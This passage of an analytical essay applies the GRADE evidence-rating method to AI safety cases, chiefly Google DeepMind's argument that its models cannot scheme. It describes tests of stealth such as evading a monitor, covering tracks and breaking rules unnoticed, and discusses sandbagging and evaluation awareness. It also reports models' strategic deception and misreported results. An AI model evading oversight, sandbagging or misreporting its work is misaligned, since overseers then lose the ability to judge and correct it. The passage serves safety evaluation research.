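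As evidence about AI audits, this experiment would start at high certainty and lose at least one level for indirectness, because a second team can repeat a measurement of smoke much more easily than a judgement about misalignment. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It is still better evidence than anything in the clinical literature on conflicts, and it supports the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

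### The Nimrod safety case

An outside reviewer can also be independent but useless. In 2006, a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of an old design, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a very hot duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

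Three organisations worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it for a project team in the defence ministry, and QinetiQ served as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard from the duct. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much was unfinished.

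QinetiQ was supposed to catch this. Haddon-Cave found that it had never clarified its role, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a critical meeting, and had not read BAE's reports, yet still supported signing off the work. The ministry's team did not catch it either. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they expected the safety case to confirm it.

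The rules on financial conflicts would not have helped much here, because the shared belief did more harm than anyone's shareholding. A written duty to read the evidence and report every unresolved hazard by number would have been more useful. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be short and "home-grown", written by the people who know the system rather than by contractors. That supports letting the developer write an AI safety case, provided that other people rate it.

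### Keeping the experts without giving them a vote

Critics of strict conflict rules usually object that they exclude the people who know most. This objection is serious in AI because much of the knowledge about how frontier models behave exists only inside the companies that train them. A panel of outsiders might not realise that a test had used an outdated prompt, or that a small change in training could explain a result.

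Medicine's compromise is that conflicted experts advise but do not vote. GIN allows them to join the discussion of particular topics, as long as the panel hears a balance of opinion. The arithmetic shows why the vote matters so much. Take a panel of nine on which four members own shares in the developer and always vote for release. This satisfies the rule that conflicted members be a minority. Suppose that each of the other five has a 20% chance of wrongly voting to release an unsafe model, independently of the rest. Release needs five votes, so a single mistake is enough, and the chance of at least one is

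1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If only the five unconflicted members vote, release needs three mistakes. The chance of that is

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

Panel members influence one another's votes, and an expert with a conflict of interest who stays in the room can sway the others without voting. Such experts should therefore present, answer questions and leave before the panel deliberates.

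A release panel built on these rules might divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Write the safety case | The developer | Must list every unresolved hazard and answer the panel's questions |
| Appoint the panel | A regulator or, until one has the power, a trust or board committee | Publishes all declarations of interest |
| Rate the evidence | Outside evaluators with access to the full evidence | A pooled fund pays them; the appointing body assigns them |
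| Recommend | Seven to nine people with no financial interest in any AI developer | Unconflicted chair; the panel records its votes and reasons |
| Decide | The company's board, or a regulator with legal power | Publishes its reasons if it departs from the recommendation |

Parts of this exist already, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over outside reviewers at Anthropic. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so competing developers can submit to the same evaluator. The panel between the evaluators and the board is still missing. Without it, METR or Apollo rates the evidence, and the developer weighs its own rating against the evaluator's.

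The ban on financial interests has to cover every developer, not only the one under review, because an employee of a rival company would profit from a delay. The panel would also need members from outside the AI industry, such as public health officials, security specialists and people who could judge what risk the public would accept. Some of them would hold strong opinions about AI. Bero and Grundy advise choosing a varied panel, which seems better than trying to find people with no opinion.

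Time is the main practical obstacle. Guideline panels often take a year or more, and developers will not delay every frontier model release that long. A standing panel could clear its members for confidential material in advance and agree on target questions and risk limits before testing starts. It would then need only the ratings and a meeting for each release. For minor updates, the evaluators could confirm that nothing important had changed, and the panel would meet only if they could not.

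## A published safety case rated step by step

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, presents a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025. It argues that the company's models were not capable enough at scheming to cause severe harm. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developer did not intend. This is a good safety case to try GRADE on because its argument is unusually explicit, the company released the tests behind it, and outsiders have reviewed it.

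### The argument and the tests

The main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". According to the argument, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant details of its own setting and use them. A model that lacks either one is therefore safe in this respect.

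Phuong and colleagues base the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

Five tasks test stealth. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and can close tickets faster by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In Cover Your Tracks, the model has to remove the traces of its own misconduct. In Classifier Evasion, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. Decision Sabotage tests whether it can sway a person's decision unnoticed. The fifth task is Oversight Pattern.

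Eleven more tasks test situational awareness. In Max Tokens, for example, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at a time. The model can complete its assignment only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

Google DeepMind has since run these tasks on later models. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a stronger relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) cover two successors.

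| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Solved 3 of 11 tasks | Solved 1 of 4 tasks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Solved 3 of 11 tasks | Solved 1 of 4 tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost 100% success on three tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

Deep Think improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, so the original model presumably did no better than the first row. The stealth score should be corrected to 2 of 5 to include a task that Google DeepMind left out. Earlier models had solved that task, and Google DeepMind assumed that Deep Think would too. Deep Think also matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and came close on Cover Your Tracks.

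### The external review

Six reviewers from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London assessed the case in April 2026. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they report spending about four person-months on the assessment. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise they relied on published documents.

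The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. That is a reason to discount their praise for the method, but readers can check their criticisms against the published tests.

The evidence for each claim was rated on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The ratings were based on three things: whether the tasks capture the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model clearly did badly on them (benchmark performance), and whether failing them means the model would lack the ability in real use (transfer).

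| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Benchmark performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer to deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The reviewers thought only Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion provided meaningful evidence that the model lacks stealth. A model could fail Strategic Rule Breaking because it plans badly. Decision Sabotage measures persuasion as much as stealth. Its results also suggest that models can be stealthy, since they swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

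Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks are variations on editing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Deep Think's score is less reassuring than it looks because the three tasks on which it did reasonably well, Disabled Tool, Read Logs and Approved Directories, apparently include one of each kind.

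Their most damaging objection is to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone at the companies responsible needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

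Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Of the two incidents, only CrowdStrike meets it, but one example is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A flaw planted on purpose can look exactly like a mistake, which weakens the possible reply that both incidents were accidents and that colleagues would be more likely to notice sabotage.

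### The same evidence under GRADE

The rating below is an original illustration, and some details of the target question are invented. Neither Google DeepMind nor the reviewers used GRADE. The population is the model, as in other claims about a model itself.

| Part | Published case | Target question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "AI model X" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, assumed to be misaligned |
| Intervention | "Internal deployment" | Use by Google DeepMind staff as a coding and research agent, with tools, memory and ordinary code review |
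| Comparison | Not stated | The same staff working without the model |
| Outcome | "Severe harm" | Covert sabotage within four months that reaches the reviewers' threshold for severe harm |
| Limit | Not stated | An added probability of 1 in 10,000 |

The four-month period comes from the case itself, which was meant to cover immediate successors for that long. The definition of internal deployment matters a great deal because the reviewers could not tell whether it meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

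**Starting level.** Evidence from both sets of tasks starts at low, the default for capability tests that a model fails, because nobody had shown that either set reliably identifies models that have the ability. People outperformed the model on the stealth tasks, which shows that the tasks are possible, but Google DeepMind tested few people and warned that the human scores should be taken "with a pinch of salt".

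**Risk of bias.** The main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation, but the reviewers found no measures against it. A model needs some situational awareness to sandbag, which is the ability these tests measure, so a model with enough of it might fail on purpose and look like a model that lacks it. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind checked a sample of transcripts for bugs and false failures and found no invalid experiments. However, it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to speed up the checks, which were not designed to detect sandbagging. The rating therefore drops by one level.

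**Inconsistency.** Scores differed greatly between tasks, but the tasks measure different skills, which is a sufficient explanation. The rating stays the same.

**Indirectness.** The tests mainly examined the model alone, in single sessions. A deployed agent may have memory, more tools, and instructions that already contain the details it would otherwise have to discover. The outcomes tested are also remote from the harm, since closing support tickets dishonestly is very different from sabotaging a company's software. Together these differences justify lowering the rating by two levels.

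**Imprecision.** In its comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave 50 attempts to every model except Deep Think. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three. This matters more for situational awareness than for stealth, because a model that overlooks a detail of its setting can try again, while one that fails at stealth gets caught and may have no second chance. With a 6% success rate, a model would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 12 independent attempts. Imprecision therefore lowers the rating for situational awareness by one level and leaves the rating for stealth unchanged. The small number of human baselines is also a form of imprecision, but it is already part of the reason stealth started at a low level.

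**Publication bias.** No deduction seems necessary, because Google DeepMind released the tests, disclosed the missing stealth task and published results that weaken its own argument, such as the improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Step | Stealth | Situational awareness | Reason | Where a careful rater could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Low | Low | No proof that the tests identify capable models | Start stealth at high, because people outperformed the model |
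| Risk of bias | −1 | −1 | No measures against sandbagging | No deduction, if the model's written reasoning shows no sign of it |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | The tasks measure different skills | −1 for stealth, because one real success can refute inability |
| Indirectness | −2 | −2 | Model tested without its full deployment setting; tasks remote from real sabotage | −1, if failing simple tasks makes harder sabotage unlikely |
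| Imprecision | 0 | −1 | 50 failures allow a 6% success rate, and a model can retry | −1 for stealth, because many copies may try at once |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | Unfavourable results published | −1, because outsiders cannot see every run |
| **Certainty of evidence** | **Very low** | **Very low** | | **Low for stealth** |

Most possible disagreements would not change the result. Evidence that starts at low can fall only one level, so a rater who ignored sandbagging and took off one level for indirectness would still end at very low. The starting level matters most. A rater who accepted the human scores as a positive control could start the stealth evidence at high, take off one level for bias and one for indirectness, and end at low.

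The premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness also needs a rating. For stealth, it rests on the comparison with employees. For situational awareness, the case cites two works, which the reviewers say show that the ability matters but not how much of it is necessary. One of them also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness. This evidence has very low certainty, and the CrowdStrike outage counts against the stealth requirement. Because the argument depends on this premise, the argument's overall rating is very low, even if stealth alone deserves a low rating. The two sets of tests also can't compensate for each other, because sandbagging could invalidate both.

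A very low rating means that these tests give little reason for confidence either way about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. Some improvements would be fairly simple. Google DeepMind could train a version of the model to be good at stealth and check that the tests identify it, which would justify starting at high. It could also test the complete agent over several sessions and look for sandbagging. The only remaining deduction would then be for the gap between the tasks and real sabotage, which would leave the evidence on stealth at moderate.

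### How the two verdicts compare

The reviewers found only weak confirmation that the model lacks the abilities that matter in deployment, and GRADE also rates the evidence for this main claim very low. The two methods also agree about narrower claims, such as whether Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably completed these tasks when tested. The tests measure this directly, so the evidence can start at high under GRADE. It then drops one level to moderate, the same rating as in the review, because the human scores are noisy and Google DeepMind described its pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary".

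However, the labels mean different things, because confirmation doesn't account for what people already believed. Someone who was already almost sure in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too unreliable to sabotage Google could accept the reviewers' verdict and remain almost sure. Under GRADE, that person would have to add the evidence behind this belief to the table.

Such evidence exists for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reports that outside testers had the model attempt to sabotage AI research. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. The testers thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way by itself during internal use. This test is much closer to the target question than a customer support task is. A systematic review of the evidence on Gemini 3 Pro would include the test, but a review of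 one developer's argument might not.

GRADE also highlights the number of attempts, which the reviewers did not analyse, and lists each reason for doubt separately. The table shows developers that more runs would help less than a more realistic test. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", perhaps because a single word such as "weak" combines several problems.

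The review was better at finding ways harm could occur without either ability. For example, a researcher might run an agent in a badly isolated test environment and mistakenly give it powerful credentials. A model that helps write monitoring software might leave gaps that a more capable successor could exploit months later. Checking the tests against GRADE's five reasons would not reveal these problems, because they are not faults in the tests. The reviewers also asked whether the company would maintain its oversight under commercial pressure, which no capability test can establish.

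The reviewers may ask too much in one respect. They note that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot establish. By that standard, every safety case based mainly on evaluations would fail, however good the evaluations were. This is a good reason to add other kinds of evidence, but developers still need a way to distinguish better tests from worse ones.

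### What the rating would support

The rating supports a conditional recommendation for internal use. Staff could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyday work that people check. They should not let it work unsupervised on software that monitors, tests or secures AI models, since sabotage there could weaken the defences against later models.

A strong recommendation against such unsupervised work would have to rely on GRADE's exception for potential catastrophe, which requires some evidence of danger. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* provides a little such evidence. It reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor acted as a red team.

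The safety case provides almost no support for public release. It covers internal use, and its central comparison assumes that the model is supervised much as an employee would be, which nobody can guarantee outside customers will do. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public product, nevertheless cited the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used it in the release decision or regarded it as exploratory research.

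By November 2025, the argument was influencing decisions. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. In the same report, Google DeepMind calls this approach to misalignment exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk under it. It therefore discounted a direct observation of bad behaviour mainly on the basis of very low certainty evidence.

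Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives the argument a formal role. It defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, the company considers its risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required". For misalignment, that conclusion depends heavily on the kind of evidence rated above.

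A model that reaches the stealth level needs periodic assessments of the remaining risk, covering public release and high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure. The framework requires a safety case only at higher levels, where a model greatly accelerates or automates AI research. Applying more scrutiny to high-risk internal uses is sensible, but the company should apply the same checks to models slightly below the stealth level because the tests are so uncertain.

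### Later models

The published case has expired by its own terms, and newer models have weakened its argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeds at Max Tokens and two other situational-awareness tasks. This is high-certainty evidence that a Gemini model has part of the capability the argument requires it to lack. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold because the model performed inconsistently on the other tasks. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the framework's capability levels. If situational awareness continues to improve, the argument will depend entirely on the stealth tests.

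Evaluation awareness is only a possible source of bias in most capability tests, but in a test of situational awareness it is also evidence of the capability, because a model that correctly recognises a test has worked out something important about its setting. It would be hard to claim that a model such as Mythos 5.2, which suspected a test in 96% of cases, lacks basic situational awareness. However, the definition also requires a model to use what it knows, and the model might fail to do that, so the observation does not settle the matter. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes it behaved worse.

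If a model recognises nearly every test and raters see signs of deliberate failure, they should take two levels off the stealth evidence for risk of bias. The final rating would still be "very low", the lowest level on the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the same rating, although the evidence about the other model is much weaker, so anyone comparing the two needs to read the reasons as well as the ratings.

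### Reuse by a fictional robot company

A safety case can also be used in a setting its authors did not anticipate. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagine a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products and has to consider whether the agent might scheme. They start from Google DeepMind's safety case as a possible ready-made component.

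The study removed the component from its main argument. It withdrew the assumption about oversight that it had inherited from Google DeepMind and developed a separate argument about overseeing the code. That argument has three timing problems: the company may respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent may become more capable while the safety case is still in force, and faulty code may already be in robots that customers have bought.

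GRADE would lead to a similar decision. RobotCorp has different staff, different code review and a product that can injure people, so evidence about a model inside Google DeepMind is even more indirect for its purposes. The study is not independent of the external review, because Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. Its practical complaint is still fair, since companies that build on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models and developers do not currently supply them.

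## Whether raters agree and whether ratings predict anything

A careful rater who trusted the human scores more could rate the stealth evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro as low instead of very low. If raters often differ like this, a grade depends on who gave it. Even if raters agreed perfectly, their grades might not predict whether a claim holds up later. Medical researchers have tested GRADE for both agreement and prediction, with mixed results.

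### How far raters agree

In a pilot published in 2005, GRADE's developers made 12 judgements about evidence, and their agreement was low. Kavanagh (2009), in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines*, points out that their average kappa was 0.27 and that kappa was below zero, or worse than chance, for four of the judgements. The developers reported that discussion helped but published no data to support this.

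*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a much better result. Ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises, then independently rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, recording a first impression of each before working through GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 on first impression to 0.66 with GRADE among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Before using GRADE, the members agreed no better than the students. Reliability did not improve further when pairs discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating.

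Everyone used GRADE second, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence twice. The figures also seem to describe the average of two people's ratings. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Mustafa and colleagues report values of 0.74 to 0.80 for three raters and 0.79 to 0.84 for four, as this formula predicts. Working backwards gives about 0.49 to 0.56 for a single rater. One person's rating of a safety case would therefore deserve much less trust than the figures for three or four raters suggest, and adding a second or third independent rater would be an easy improvement.

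Agreement was lower in *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012). Four experienced reviewers, working in pairs, rated the evidence in three of their research centre's reviews. The table gives kappas where Hartling and colleagues could calculate them, and otherwise the percentage of ratings on which the pair agreed.

| | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendon tears | Hip fracture pain |
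|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The reviewers had trouble rating precision every time. They often had no accepted figure for the smallest effect that would matter, and they were unsure whether the usual sample-size rule applied to evidence that a treatment makes no difference. Safety cases mostly make claims of no difference, so their raters would face the same problem unless someone had set the smallest effect that matters in advance.

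The perfect agreement on directness is only partly reassuring because Hartling and colleagues checked only for surrogate outcomes and missing head-to-head comparisons, not whether the patients matched the question. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) asked two raters about this when they tested Stewart and colleagues' network in the second part of *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*. Agreement was very low on whether the populations and interventions matched, a judgement that raters would constantly have to make about AI evaluations.

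The same test shows the limits of stricter rules. Two researchers who answered the network's checklist separately reached a kappa of 0.79 on the overall rating. But kappa was only 0.35 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.87) between a newcomer to GRADE who used the checklist and an experienced member of the Working Group who rated the same 15 reviews in the ordinary way. The researchers had already adjusted the network to bring it closer to GRADE. A checklist can make its users agree with one another but not with an expert, and kappa measures only agreement, not whose ratings are correct.

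### Whether high grades last longer

Researchers usually test whether grades predict anything by checking how much later trials change the result. If the evidence deserved a high rating, the result should not change much. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, had reviewers grade 160 bodies of evidence using the US government's version of GRADE, then checked whether each estimate stayed stable as further studies came in.

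In a survey, 208 people who produce or use systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected at most 33% of estimates in the lowest grade to remain stable, but 54% did on the strictest definition. Given one stable and one unstable estimate, someone using the grades to pick the stable one would be right about 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

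The shortfall for high grades is uncertain because only 17 of the 160 had one. The 95% interval around 71% runs from roughly 47% to 87%, which just includes what people expected. The sample may also make weak evidence look more reliable than it is. The study used results that Cochrane reviewers had eventually graded high as its reference points, so it left out treatments whose evidence never became convincing.

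A later study found a clearer difference. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) compared the original and updated versions of 150 Cochrane reviews.

| Certainty in the original review | Reviews | Same direction and statistical significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

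High-certainty evidence remained stable, but stability did not clearly differ among the three lower grades. It fell more consistently with the number of limitations that raters had recorded: 93% of results were stable with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The reasons behind a grade may therefore be at least as informative as the grade itself.

In medicine, the distinction between low and very low certainty has not predicted stability. This is a problem for AI because most evidence about catastrophic risk would be rated low or very low. A developer might use the distinction to decide access, admitting vetted users when certainty is low but only researchers when it is very low. That rule may still be a sensible precaution, but the developer shouldn't defend it by claiming that low-certainty claims are known to fail less often than very-low-certainty ones.

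An estimate can also be stable but wrong if every new study has the same bias as the old ones. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could produce the same reassuring result for years. A good test of the ratings would therefore need to compare them with something other than more evaluations of the same kind.

### The main criticisms

GRADE's four levels are ordered but have no fixed distance between them, and raters have to decide how serious a problem must be to lower the rating by a level. Kavanagh objects that the method adds and subtracts things that have no common unit, such as sparse data and a dose-response effect. Trials that lose one level for bias and one for imprecision end up at low, where an observational study with no special problems starts. More patients would reduce the imprecision but not the bias, and a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell which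 problem remains.

Kavanagh also cites advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2004 an expert group recommended giving antibiotics quickly and assigned this advice the lowest grade on an older scale. In 2008, using GRADE, it made almost the same recommendation a strong one, although the new studies had added nothing to what doctors knew. This example is weaker than it seems because the older scale used one label for both the strength of a recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For patients without shock, the 2008 grade combined a strong recommendation with the lowest rating for evidence, so the group's opinion of the evidence had hardly changed.

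A formal grade may also lend authority to weak studies. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter responding to the Core GRADE series, argues that people use GRADE to make flawed trials look credible when they should be asking for better ones. Kavanagh fears that a confident grade could prevent better trials, because an ethics board may see no need to test something that a guideline already strongly recommends. Guideline writers using another grading system gave high-grade support to aprotinin, a heart surgery drug that later turned out to increase deaths. An AI developer could similarly misuse a grade by treating "moderate" as permission to stop testing.

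GRADE is also easier to apply to drugs than to complex interventions. City programmes against obesity have many parts, differ from place to place and are hard to randomise, so most of the evidence about them starts with a rating of low. Hartling and colleagues object that GRADE gives all nonrandomised studies the same starting rating, although a careful study that follows people forward and adjusts for their differences is less prone to bias than a crude review of past records. *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* explains that the GRADE Working Group set up a project group for public health after users reported continuing difficulties. Releasing an AI model is more like running a public health programme than prescribing a pill, because its effects depend on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and what other tools people have.

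GRADE's defenders reply that the method is meant to make judgements transparent, not identical. The data partly support them, since trained raters agreed with each other much more when they used GRADE, and when they disagreed, researchers could often find out why. Llewellyn and colleagues traced three disagreements to one policy question, whether to lower a rating when a trial report leaves out details of its methods, and settled it for all later ratings. Raters who had only called a trial "convincing" or "unconvincing" would not have had such a specific question to settle.

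But transparency is not enough when a decision depends automatically on the grade. If a company may release a model at moderate certainty but not at low, a difference of one level between two reasonable raters changes the outcome. Transparency also does not address the finding that the lower grades predict little. Kavanagh would instead rely on experienced clinicians who consider the context and the guideline authors' conflicts of interest, but this approach has no better record. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, experts did poorly when they relied on their general impressions.

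### Simplifying and automating the method

Part of the disagreement between raters probably comes from the instructions. By 2025, GRADE guidance was spread over 20 years of articles, some of them out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for the new series. Core GRADE covers comparisons of one intervention with one alternative and adds flow charts to guide raters through each decision. It also treats certainty as a continuum, so raters can note when a case is close to the line between two levels. Core GRADE was developed independently, and the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it.

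The Working Group has its own project, GRADErater, which will partly automate the ratings. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team turned official guidance into explicit decision rules for each reason to rate down, had GRADE experts check the rules, and built a first version from them. The team is now evaluating the rules and the interface, and will seek the Working Group's formal approval after revising them. Generative AI features will come later. The project's principles include transparency and human oversight.

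Earlier tools give a rough idea of what to expect. One, described in *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), matched human ratings for 63% of 115 Cochrane reviews, with a kappa of 0.44. Hartling's reviewers reached about the same level of agreement in the best of their three cases. The tool was nearly perfect at checking the number of participants and weakest on risk of bias, which requires more interpretation. A review, *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), found 12 tools, half of them still experimental and in need of human oversight.

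Language models may also give ratings that are too high. In *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, a language model scored clinical guidelines on a standard checklist of how well they were developed. Its scores averaged 12.5 percentage points above those of human appraisers, with little difference for clarity of presentation but a 22-point gap for stakeholder involvement. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, cite another study in which the gap was between 22 and 60 points, depending on the topic. These scores are not certainty ratings, and newer models may do better, but anyone using a model to rate a safety case should check whether its ratings are also too high.

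Guyatt's group is building a separate tool, and *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) describes what people must still do. They specify the question, the source of the baseline risk, the threshold and the smallest important difference for every outcome, and they decide how much of the evidence can come from badly run studies before the rating drops. The AI must then justify every key decision, and someone with a deep understanding of GRADE checks its reasons. Guyatt thinks current AI is far from being able to move from evidence to recommendations. That opinion may soon be out of date, but stated reasons are useful however capable the rater is, because someone else can check them.

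### When a model rates its own relatives

A language model that rates a safety case may be rating evidence about itself or a closely related model. Google DeepMind has used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help check test transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. As with automated graders and the Delphi panel of language models, related models may make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may also share mistakes, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

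The difficulty is worse when the safety case claims that the model is trustworthy. Suppose an honest model would approve a set of evidence 90% of the time, while a scheming model that wanted to be released would always approve it. An approval is then about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely from the scheming model as from the honest one, so it is very weak evidence against release. A specific criticism, such as that an evaluation used the wrong version, is more useful because people can confirm it without trusting the model. Developers could therefore use related models to look for faults in a safety case but give their approval no weight.

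Guyatt's human check would help only if the checker looked beyond the model's explanation. In peralice's honeypot experiments, Fable 5.2 misreported numbers, and its convincing explanation initially hid this.

Researchers could measure favouritism by having several models and human experts rate the same evidence with the models' names removed. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), a model gives an average of 2.6 to evidence about its own family and 2.1 to evidence about other families, while human experts give 2.2 and 2.1. The model's apparent favouritism is

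(2.6 − 2.1) − (2.2 − 2.1) = 0.4

or nearly half a level. Subtracting the human difference allows for the possibility that the evidence about that family really is better. Researchers could also plant known flaws in some of the safety cases and compare how often the model misses them in evidence about its own family and about others.

### Testing the ratings on AI safety cases

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how closely reviewers of AI safety cases agree, or compared their ratings with later incidents. The examples discussed so far are isolated cases. METR and Anthropic interpreted the same private evidence about AI-accelerated research somewhat differently. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case produced only one set of ratings. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model's behaviour in the cybersecurity incident, but one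 failure does not show how often such audits fail.

A proper test could begin by measuring agreement. Organisers would recruit twelve panels of three people with no financial interest in any AI developer, and randomly assign six panels to a GRADE-based method. The other six would use the same four labels but rely on their own judgement. Using separate groups would avoid the problem in Mustafa and colleagues' study, where everyone used GRADE second. All the panels would rate the same 60 claims from 20 safety cases, with the target question, the limit and the evidence already set out. The panels would have no contact with one another.

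A standard approximation gives the number of independent claims needed to estimate a panel's reliability r with k panels and a 95% interval of total width w:

n ≈ 1 + 8 × 1.96² × (1 − r)² × (1 + (k − 1)r)² / (k(k − 1)w²)

With six panels and a true reliability of 0.6, 40 independent claims would give an interval from about 0.47 to 0.73. Claims from the same safety case will resemble one another. With three claims per case and a correlation of 0.25 between them, the usual correction divides the number of claims by 1.5, so 60 claims give about as much precision as 40 independent ones.

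The panels could not review each safety case from scratch. The outside review of the scheming case took about four person-months, so having 12 panels each review 20 cases that way would take 80 person-years. If organisers prepared the evidence and panel members spent a day on each claim, the ratings would take 2,160 person-days, or about ten person-years.

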